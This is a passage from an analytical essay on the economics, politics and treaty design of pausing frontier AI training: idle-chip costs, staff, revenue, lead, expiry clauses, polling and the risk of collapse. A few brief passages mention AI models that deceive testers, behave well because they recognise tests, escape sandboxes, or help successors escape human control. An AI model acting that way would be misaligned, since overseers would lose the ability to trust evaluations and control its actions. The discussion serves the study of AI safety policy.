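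This rent suggests that depreciation greatly understates what chip time is worth. If each chip cost $45,000, including its share of the buildings and networks, Colossus 1 would have cost about $10 billion. The price per chip is a guess, but at that price 11 days of rent would be more than seven times 11 days of depreciation over five years. Electricity explains only a few million dollars of the gap. Most of the gap probably exists because customers will pay more when computing is scarce.

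A paused developer with its own data centres could take advantage of the same scarcity by renting them out, perhaps at a profit. But the customers most willing to pay such prices are other frontier developers (Anthropic rents from xAI, for example), and renting chips to a rival helps it catch up.

### Staff

On 2 March 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere unless the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty banning them. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 had ended with a series of Soviet tests, and some people wanted to try another moratorium while keeping American laboratories ready to test at any time. Kennedy said his administration had studied this idea thoroughly and found it impossible. He argued that a free society cannot keep its top scientists focused on preparing for an experiment that may never take place, at an unknown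 date, and that staff at large laboratories cannot stay fully alert on standby while they wait for another country to break an agreement.

Kennedy was defending a decision to test, and he gave no figures on scientists who had left. His reasoning also assumes that the scientists have nothing else that interests them as much and don't know when their work will resume. It fits a complete halt to frontier AI with no planned end, but not a two-week stop in RL, when the same researchers can study the models they already have and know roughly when they will train the next one.

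There is little evidence so far that researchers leave a developer because it paused. The known departures mostly suggest that they leave over too little caution. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they thought it was pushing the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. OpenAI lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff around the time of its summer pause, though The Next Web does not give their reasons.

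This evidence is lopsided because safety researchers who resign in protest want people to know, while engineers who move to a faster company have no reason to announce why. The pauses of 2026 were also too short to show whether people would lose patience.

Amodei claims that caution attracts staff. He writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the other companies to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei also has an interest in believing that his strategy works, and he doesn't say how many recruits gave each reason.

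Even if he is right, those people joined a careful company that was also at the frontier. *All at One Company*, a commentary on Anthropic's hiring, describes the company's pitch as building powerful AI carefully before someone else builds it carelessly. It mentions senior people, such as Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger, who took less senior positions there to do hands-on work. A short pause makes the company's claim to be careful more believable, but a long one gives someone else time to build powerful AI first, and people who accepted a lesser title to build frontier models may be among the first to leave.

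A developer can reduce the risk by giving its staff other work. For its spring effort, Anthropic moved researchers out of pretraining and RL, in addition to the 150 product engineers already mentioned, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. If the 150 engineers were away for two to three months each, the company gave up roughly 25 to 38 person-years of product work.

The autumn reassignments look harder to undo. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and by 30 November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. In the spring, each team knew what it had to finish before it could return to its old job. An indefinite move gives people less reason to think of themselves as waiting, which partly answers Kennedy's objection. It also slows a restart, because the company would have to take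 leaders off work they now run.

### Revenue

Customers lose nothing on the day a training halt begins, because the models they pay for keep running. The developer loses revenue later if the next model goes on sale late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause could delay Astra's release, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned a delay.

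Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, according to its accounts. If a pause delayed all of this growth by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower at every later point, or $2.7 billion lower in a quarter like the third. If Lifland is right that six weeks without pretraining delay capabilities by only two or three days, the loss would be $140 million to $210 million a quarter. Both estimates are probably too high, because some growth comes from more people using existing models. But even the smaller one is more than twice the depreciation on the idle cluster.

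Delaying a model also postpones some price cuts. Lower prices on new versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. But a rival's price cuts could force Anthropic to lower its prices before the new model is released, in which case the delay would save nothing.

A developer that pauses can recover some of the lost revenue later from customers who wait for its model, but those who sign long contracts with a competitor may be gone for years. More customers will sign such contracts as the delay grows. OpenAI is less able to absorb these losses than its size suggests, because it does not expect to make a profit before 2030.

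Investors didn't seem worried by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption may have moved the price more than the delay did. AI stocks had fallen in September after several companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Investors may mind a slower industry more than a six-week delay at one company, but two price movements can't establish that.

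Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. To judge the delay by its cost, an outsider would need to know which sales Anthropic expected to lose, and the company hasn't published an estimate.

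### Lead

In Gan's learn-then-replay plan, a developer that starts a year late follows its old path with one eighth of its computing instead of one half. It needs the same *amount* of research computing at each stage as it would have needed without the pause, but its total has quadrupled in the meantime, so that amount is a smaller *share*. After *m* months the share is

½ × 2^(−*m*/6)

which gives 43% after six weeks and 25% after six months.

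At the restart, the computing no longer needed for research is one and a half times the developer's total computing a year earlier. The developer can use it to serve customers or do more safety research.

But the developer still reaches every milestone a year late. To recover some of that time, it has to put more than one eighth into capability research. Gan's assumptions give this trade-off:

| Share for capability research after a one-year pause | Time from restart to the last milestone | Final delay |
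|---|---|---|
| One half | 11.2 months | about 5 months |
| 27% | 14 months | 8 months |
| One eighth | 18 months | 12 months |

A developer therefore can't use the same new chips for both safety and catching up. One that fears its rival will tend to choose the top row, where it gives up most of the extra safety research that waiting had made possible.

The plan in the top row doesn't fully undo the delay either. When the developer restarts, it is 12 months behind where it would have been, and it recovers the time only gradually. A rival may overtake it before it catches up. Gan therefore measures how much lead a plan uses up by taking the plan's longest delay at any milestone, and by that measure the plans in all three rows use up a full year. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

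The result also assumes that the developer's computing grows at the same rate whether or not it pauses. But a company buys chips with revenue and investors' money, and a long pause may reduce both. If computing only doubled during the year and then returned to its usual growth, the developer would need a quarter of it for research, or half if it bought no chips that year. Gan's model also omits resignations, and it includes the rival only as a limit on how late the developer may be. A real rival would be buying chips too, so having four times as many as before the pause would give the returning developer no advantage over it.

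How far a pause sets a developer back depends on its timing as well as its length. At full speed, Gan's developer takes 18 months to cover the range of capability, and it covers the upper half in the last three. A month lost near the end therefore means much more lost progress than a month lost at the beginning. Saving the pause for the last moment, as Alexander recommends, would set a developer back a lot against rivals that kept going, but his plan includes the rivals stopping as well.

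How much lead a developer loses by pausing also depends on what else slows its rivals. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post estimates that OpenAI lost about six weeks to its own safety problems in the autumn. If that is right, Anthropic's delay may have lost it little ground to OpenAI, its closest competitor, regardless of how much it lost to Google or the Chinese developers.

A developer that can't spare the time for a pause could give up revenue for safety instead. One rule Gan studies moves chips from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. This uses up none of the developer's lead, but customers get less compute. Because capability research doesn't pause, the developer's models become more dangerous on the same dates as before unless the extra research protects against them.

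### The cost of one more day

Before it pauses, a developer has to weigh all these losses against what it hopes to learn. Once it has paused, nothing it does next can change the losses so far, so only the further losses from continuing count. Losses that are part of the decision to start a pause in the option-value argument therefore become a reason to end it in the collapse argument.

| Cost | One more day in the second week | One more day in the tenth month |
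|---|---|---|
| Chips | About $5.5 million for an idle $10 billion cluster, less whatever the chips earn elsewhere | Less for the old chips, which have lost value, but new ones may now stand idle too |
| Contracts | Rent that the developer owes anyway | Less, if it has cancelled some contracts, but then it can't restart at once |
| Staff | Almost nothing if people have other work | Possibly a resignation, and a team that is harder to rebuild |
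| Revenue | Nothing, unless a release slips | Sales of a model that would have been out by now, and customers lost to rivals |
| Lead | One day out of several weeks or months | One day further behind, if a rival has already drawn level |

If the monthly cost of a pause rises over time, a developer should restart sooner, even if it ignores its rivals. In the earlier example, where each month cost 1, the developer did best to restart after seven months. If the monthly cost instead starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 each month, it does best to restart after four. Outsiders who expected seven months might call this a collapse, but the developer is following the same reasoning that led it to pause. It would be a collapse if the developer had found a serious danger and restarted before dealing with it because a rival had released a better model.

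Developers have cited the loss of their lead more openly than the other losses as a reason not to hold back. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026, one of its executives told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A developer can find other work for its chips and staff and negotiate shorter contracts in advance, but it has much less influence over how fast its competitors move. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, quoted by The Next Web, expected the length and strength of OpenAI's effort to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

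## How a pause ends, and whether a set end makes it easier to adopt

A developer that can restart whenever it likes has to decide every day whether continuing the pause is worth the loss. Rules made in advance can remove that decision, and supporters hope that a clear end will also make a pause easier to accept. A pause can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a stated condition, when whoever imposed it chooses to lift it, or when a participant withdraws because of an extraordinary event.

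| How the pause ends | What keeps it going | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Supporters win a renewal | Developers prepare to restart on the day, and opponents of the pause stall until it arrives |
| When developers meet a condition | Nobody shows that the condition holds | Developers train models to pass the test, or opponents of AI obstruct it |
| At the decision-maker's discretion | The decision-maker resists pressure to restart | Lobbyists exaggerate a rival's progress |
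| By withdrawal after an extraordinary event | No important participant gives notice | A participant calls an ordinary event extraordinary, or prepares in secret before giving notice |

An expiry date matters most when legislators disagree. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the US Senate. If senators split 50-50 over a pause, its supporters can't renew it, so a pause with an expiry date lapses. Without an expiry date, the pause continues because its opponents can't repeal it.

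A condition for ending a pause can put the burden on developers, who must prove that their models are safe before the pause ends, or on an auditor, who must keep finding dangers to extend it. It also matters who judges whether the condition has been met. OpenAI in September 2026 and Anthropic in its winter delay both named conditions for restarting, but each kept that judgement for itself, which is close to restarting at its own discretion.

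### Exits from treaties

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments could end an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke looks for precedents in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, START (the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear arms), the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the ban on biological weapons, the two global treaties against spreading and possessing nuclear weapons, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly cover a state that wants to leave before that point. START, for example, ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension, and let either side withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests".

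This gap is understandable, because nobody who negotiated a ban on biological weapons expected anthrax to become safe. Most people who want an AI pause, however, hope that developers will eventually be able to restart safely. Negotiators of an AI agreement would therefore have to write its most important clause, the one on restarting, without a precedent.

Finke judges possible endings by how well they track the real risk, how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily outsiders can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them, in that order of importance. Four of the options receive these grades:

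| Ending | Tracks the risk | Leaves governments free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A time limit is easy to check, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the wait to prepare for a bigger effort. They could buy chips, build data centres and design the next run without breaking a rule that covers only training. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a developer that stops large runs for a year can resume with four times as much. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 summary of a debate about pausing AI, calls this a compute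 overhang. One large jump replaces a year of gradual progress, during which people could have found faults in weaker models first.

Negotiators could restrict the preparations too, but then inspectors would have to watch purchases and construction as well as training. Lifting the cap gradually, as Finke envisages, is probably easier. If the cap doubled when the year ended and doubled again three months later, developers would reach the fourfold level in two steps and could study the models from the first step before taking the second. Lobbyists would still know when to press governments not to renew the limits.

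Conditions based on safety research are more closely tied to whether models are safe, but a developer can meet one without making its models safe. Finke describes a test of a system meant to block harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When a similar challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had made restarting depend on the first result, they would have approved a system that soon failed. Counting AI incidents is simpler, but somebody who wants the pause to continue could cause one on purpose. Having few incidents under strict limits is also weak evidence of what would happen without them.

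Finke would postpone the choice. An agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or let them end. The delay would give experts time to develop better tests. But an extension would need agreement too, so a government that wanted to restart development would only have to reject every proposal and wait for the limits to end.

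### Why four months' notice

Finke would also let a government withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke bases this number on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The governments inside the agreement want to be free to train larger models before that country catches up, so the notice period shouldn't be longer than the construction. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months to build, but one frontier facility took only about four. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

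The calculation assumes that governments notice the construction on the day it starts. If they need two months to find the site, they are still bound for two months after it opens. That may not matter much, because the newcomer still has to train a model there before it catches up. A bigger problem is that a government can prepare before it gives notice. Its partners would then have four months to respond to a restart it had been planning for a year. If the United States or China left, the other would be very unlikely to stay, so one withdrawal could end the whole agreement.

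Finke recommends the withdrawal clause only because a country outside the agreement might catch up. Even without it, governments would have some way out. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty if nobody foresaw the change, if the original circumstances were essential to its consent, and if the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify.

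### Pausing now or at the threshold

*Pause For Thought* summarises a debate held a few months after thousands of people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. But the debate's organisers couldn't find anybody to defend that proposal. Most participants thought AI companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway, so a six-month pause would have stopped very little.

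Some of them preferred a conditional pause that starts only when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Nobody has to stop anything when they agree to it, which should make it easier to accept. Waiting also gives safety researchers stronger models to study. The "surgical pause" sets the length of a pause as well as its timing. The leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes slightly before its lead runs out. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and still be first.

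This requires the leader to know how close the danger is and how far behind its rivals are. Supporters suggest estimating both cautiously. The American lead over China is between four and nine months, so a cautious planner would pause for less than four months.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue for stopping well before the threshold, because nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model and setting the limit too high could do immense harm. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers have already passed the upper limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The halt would last until people could build superintelligence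 safely, potentially for decades.

They also doubt that a later pause would work as well. As chips spread and more companies learn to make them, inspectors will find it harder to check who is training what. The hardest alignment problems may appear only in models so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure, which weakens the case for waiting until there are better models to study. A fixed limit on computing also becomes less strict as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given result halves each year, a training run at the limit in three years will achieve what takes eight times as much computing today.

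These arguments are convincing about the size of training runs, but developers can also test what a model does. OpenAI had early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, so people can sometimes anticipate a dangerous ability. Hacking is relatively easy to test, but no comparable test exists for whether a model would help its successors escape human control. A model that can deceive its testers may also pass any test they devise, and testing a finished model is too late if the danger arises during training.

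A conditional pause can allow for this by setting its trigger well below the dangerous level. The less people trust their tests, the lower they should set it, and with very poor tests the pause has to begin almost immediately. Faster progress also shortens the warning a trigger gives, for example from a year to six months if models improve twice as fast.

### Are temporary limits easier to pass?

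Part of the option-value argument is that companies and governments will accept a temporary pause more readily than a permanent limit. Lawmakers have used expiry dates for centuries, and *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) explains the trade-offs. A temporary law is almost certainly easier to pass than a permanent one. It also takes less effort to defend at first, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal when the law will soon expire. But renewing it is harder than keeping a permanent law in place.

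Suppose a permanent pause takes 10 units of effort to pass and 1 a year to defend, while a three-year pause takes 7 to pass, none to defend, and 7 for each renewal. If supporters need three years, the temporary law takes 7 units and the permanent one takes 13. If they turn out to need nine years, the temporary law takes 21 and the permanent one takes 19. The temporary law saves effort if the pause should be short, but its supporters will need a lot more effort later if the work isn't finished when the pause expires.

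Lawmakers sometimes renew temporary laws and sometimes let them lapse. Gersen mentions the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001. Congress renewed most of its expiring provisions in March 2006 after an intense debate. At about the same time, it let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse despite proposals to make the ban permanent. Gersen favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks because lawmakers act with poor information and under public pressure, and can correct themselves once they know more. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates usually bring better information or more flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, reply that this criticism is compelling for tax law but doesn't apply everywhere. AI seems closer to Gersen's case than to tax law because the facts are changing quickly, but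 lawmakers will learn from a short pause only if somebody uses it to gather information.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) found that giving a law an expiry date did not increase support for it overall. In the experiment, 1,639 American adults each received one of 18 randomly assigned descriptions of a law on drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral, and it had no expiry date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. Expiry dates made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Earlier research had suggested that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass, but lawmakers may add such clauses mainly to bills that already have a good chance.

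The participants were members of the public, not legislators, and neither subject has much to do with AI. The partisan difference may matter less for an AI pause, since people in both parties worry about AI. Still, this is the most direct test of the claim, and on average the expiry date made no difference.

### What governments accept

The evidence from treaties is more favourable. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) examined 234 randomly chosen international agreements and found that more than half had a limited duration. The share was just over half for environmental agreements and above 80% for economic ones, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020). *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) argues that governments choose limited terms more often when they are unsure how an agreement will work out, and that they may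 not commit at all without such terms.

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how a set end can make an agreement easier to adopt. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could all accept quotas that they would renegotiate a few years later. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos thinks the United States, which joined mainly for Cold War reasons, would probably have refused an agreement with no end date.

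China might take a similar view of an AI agreement. A permanent cap could leave it in second place forever, while a five-year cap would let it bargain again from a stronger position. The comparison with coffee quotas has limits, because a country that cheats on an AI cap might gain a decisive lead before the next round of talks, rather than just some extra coffee sales.

*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. Governments may choose limited terms for easier subjects, so adding an end date to an AI treaty might not halve the negotiating time. But even a modestly shorter negotiation would be valuable if one side had already paused and was losing its lead during the talks.

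### What voters and leaders accept

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulation is in place, and 16% opposed it. Support depends heavily on the alternative. In a poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

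Voters treated local data centres in much the same way. Given a choice between banning them and allowing them without AI rules, 57% chose the ban, but support fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Voters gave these answers before experiencing any drawbacks of a ban, so a tally of local data-centre moratoria, with their planned and actual end dates, would be better evidence of how temporary limits work in practice.

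These polls don't compare a temporary ban with a permanent one, so they can't show how much support the time limit adds. Both "temporary" bans would also end when a condition is met, not on a set date, so they would last 30 years if research took that long to prove the systems safe. Wording matters too. In the same survey by the AI Policy Institute, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, which could amount to a long pause without using the word "ban". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) sums up its September poll by saying that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

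American leaders were much less receptive that month. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they create, but also stressed staying ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites Reuters for both remarks. President Trump also cited China in pushing back against a slowdown, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In the poll that article reports, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and slightly fewer than half considered competing with China highly important.

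An end date reassures people who fear that a pause will never end, but it does little to answer Johnson, who is worried about what China would do during the pause. With a six-month limit, the United States would lose at most six months, but by some estimates that is its whole lead. A promise that China would stop too might persuade him, but Chinese commentators distrusted the American proposals. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

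Companies might accept a slowdown more easily than a complete stop. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that leading developers delay their next release by two weeks and add two weeks to the delay after each release, up to a maximum of perhaps 12 weeks, which they would reach at the sixth release. They could shorten the delays if somebody outside the agreement pulled ahead. This would be easier on investors than a sudden halt. But it is easier to accept partly because it delays only releases, which restrains developers much less than a halt in training.

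An end date also wins support only if opponents believe in it. In 2017, Congress gave many of its tax cuts an expiry date, which reduced their projected cost over ten years from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. According to Underhill and Ayres, critics objected that the lower figure hid the true cost because a later Congress would probably extend the cuts. AI companies could likewise suspect that Congress would renew a six-month pause, and they would then resist it almost as hard as a permanent one. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, finds that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and lawmakers have to choose renewal actively. But companies can also easily wait out a pause that is certain to end.

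### When a pause might never end

In the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* describes, Matthew Barnett worried that people who ask for a short, well-planned pause might get one that drags on. He pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was meant to last three months, might be another example. Barnett also pointed to regulators so strict that almost nobody could build a nuclear power plant for decades. He thought an indefinite AI pause would either collapse, with developers suddenly using all the computing power they had accumulated, or require increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

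*Pause For Thought* argues that a global treaty is more likely to fail or never be signed than to lead to tyranny. As chips and training methods improve, people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to restrict laptops and gaming machines to maintain the pause, and most people who now dislike AI wouldn't support that. But this only implies that a pause can't last forever. It could still last decades longer than anyone intended, and people a century ago might have been equally sure that California could never make it so hard to build houses.

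Whether a pause drags on or collapses probably depends most on who hasn't joined it. If a capable rival keeps training, pressure to restart grows as it catches up. Nora Belrose, another participant in the debate, expected this pressure to make it hard to lift a pause gradually. The pressure doesn't arise if every country that could catch up has joined and inspectors can verify that they have stopped.

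The burden of proof matters almost as much. A law that lets developers restart only after they prove their models safe could delay them for a very long time. By the rule used earlier for sandbox escapes, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure to be confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. Even then, testers would learn little about how a model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well because it recognises the test.

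A long pause also gains supporters who never cared about its original purpose. Ron Theusch, a truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, and he would have just as much reason to want the pause to continue if researchers solved alignment. About eight in ten Americans consider it highly important for the government to protect workers, so politicians could win votes by extending the pause even then. Companies already selling good models might also support an extension, since it would keep new competitors from overtaking them.

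The company pauses of 2026 had almost none of these features. They lasted weeks, each company could end its own, and rivals outside them kept working, so the pauses were much more likely to collapse than to become permanent. The fate of an American law that didn't bind China would be harder to predict. A divided Congress might be unable to repeal it, even as Chinese progress made keeping it more and more damaging. Barnett's worry applies best to a treaty between the United States and China with strict inspections, a demand for proof of safety and no end date. Researchers who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone might accept that risk, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft openly allows for a halt lasting decades. People who want a short pause to study current models have good reason to insist on an expiry date, even though their opponents could wait for it.

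## Why restraint that is easy to lift may collapse

Some pauses drag on, and others collapse because competition ends them before they have served their purpose. Withdrawing a pledge to pause for the same reason also counts as a collapse. A collapse can look much like success from outside, because the public learns only that training has resumed, and not whether the developer responded to competition, met the condition it had set, or found that the danger it feared doesn't exist.

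An outsider can tell a justified restart from a collapsed pause by asking whether the developer would have had good reason to restart if no rival had made progress in the meantime. It would if it had repaired a leaking sandbox, or if new tests had shown that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the sandbox still leaks and the only change is that a competitor has released a better model, the pause has collapsed.

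The test requires a record, made on the first day, of what the pause was for and what would end it. When OpenAI restarted its largest run in August 2026, it said that its new requirements were in place and mentioned no competitor. By that account the restart passes the test, but outsiders could not verify it. Companies are unlikely to announce that a pause has collapsed, so the timing of a restart is useful evidence. A restart four days after a rival's release, with the models failing as many tests as before, would look suspicious. So would an unexplained loosening of the condition, such as from one escape per thousand attempts to one per two hundred.

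Abandoning a pause under pressure can still be the right decision. If a rival has already released the capability that the developer was holding back, further restraint may protect nobody. So a pause can collapse even if the developer began it with good intentions.

### Why a sensible plan stops being sensible

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect any houses there. But if people build there anyway, protecting the houses becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this build. The announced policy is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that it was best when the government made it but stops being best later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

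A pledge to pause can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer makes one partly to persuade its rivals to pause too. Pausing alone would leave it 10 worse off, and a joint pause would leave it 20 better off. If the rivals are sure the pledge will hold, they follow with probability 0.5, so the pledge has an expected value of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. But if they refuse, keeping the pledge would leave the developer 10 worse off than dropping it, so the developer drops it.

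The rivals can foresee that too. They worry that the developer will restart after they stop, so the chance that they follow falls to, say, 0.1. The pledge is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. The developer would have been better off unable to change its mind, but it has no easy way to make its pledge binding.

These numbers apply only if a firm pledge attracts followers. If rivals mainly see it as a sign that they can overtake safely, and only 20% would follow, a binding pledge is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10 = −4, and the developer shouldn't make one. Much of the argument about Anthropic's pledge depends on which kind of rival the company faces.

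In models of technology races, caution also depends on the size of the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. When the teams know each other's strength, the leader takes only as much care as its margin over the second team allows. It therefore becomes less careful as that team gets closer, even if its values and the danger stay the same. The risk of disaster in the model also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids time inconsistency, but their model has no rival.

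### How false alarms add up

Developers don't know exactly where their rivals stand, so they react to news, and some of it is wrong. Nolan reports, for example, that Anthropic had not confirmed the encryption rumours about it in late November 2026, and that some experts thought parts of the story were overblown or based on errors. A competitor holding back its own models at the time would have had to decide whether the rumours were a reason to restart.

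If there is a 5% chance each month that a scare ends the pause, the chance that it lasts a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. At 10% a month, that chance is about 28%.

| Monthly chance that a scare ends the pause | Survives six weeks | Six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The short pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of whether a long one would hold. A company with a 10% risk each month of ending its pause early will usually complete a six-week pause but almost never a three-year one.

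Adding participants also raises the risk. If five developers pause together, each has a 1% chance of panicking and restarting in a given month, and one restart ends the pause for everyone, the monthly risk of collapse is 4.9%. This calculation treats months and developers as independent, but in practice the same rumour reaches all five at once, and scares probably become more frequent as rivals catch up.

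A developer can reduce the danger of restarting over a false report by checking before it acts. Suppose a rival leaps ahead in 1% of months. News reports appear for 90% of these leaps, but false reports also appear in 5% of the other months. Only about 15% of the reports are true, and a developer that restarts at the first report has a 46% chance of responding to a false one within a year. That chance drops to about 3% if the developer waits for a second report that is equally reliable and independent, not another newspaper repeating the same leak. However, it then misses 19% of the real leaps instead of 10%.

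### What the risk of collapse does to option value

In the worked example on option value, a pause added 20*d* − *c* to the developer's expected payoff, where *d* is the chance that the pause reveals a danger that exists and *c* is its cost. Let *q* now be the chance that the developer lifts the pause before it has learned anything. (The same letter earlier stood for the chance that a rival builds the system anyway.) The net gain becomes

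20*d*(1 − *q*) − *c*

With *d* at 0.5 and *c* at 4, a pause that is certain to last has a net gain of 6. The gain falls to 3 at *q* = 0.3, and the pause produces a net loss above *q* = 0.6. If the pause yields no information until the end of a year, the 5% monthly risk of collapse makes *q* 0.46 and reduces the net gain to 1.4. The 10% monthly risk makes *q* 0.72 and produces a net loss of 1.2.

The formula slightly understates the gain from a pause, because it includes the full cost even when the pause ends early. If a collapsed pause costs half as much on average, the gain is 6 − 8*q* and the pause is worthwhile up to *q* = 0.75. The year-long pause at 10% then just about breaks even.

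It also assumes that all the learning comes at the end. In another version of the example, each month cost 1 and revealed a tenth of the remaining hidden danger, and the best length was seven months. If a scare has a 10% chance of ending the pause each month, and only that month's learning is lost when it does, the best length falls to six months. With a 5% chance, it stays at seven. Collapse therefore does by far the most damage to a pause with a single distant goal, such as solving alignment. A developer that reviews its training environments one at a time, by contrast, keeps the finished reviews even if the pause ends early.

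### Anthropic's pledge and its removal

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. If its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that no other company had published such a framework before and that 11 have done so since.

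The pledge always had an exit, and Anthropic widened it over time:

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | When it could go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fell behind its models | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
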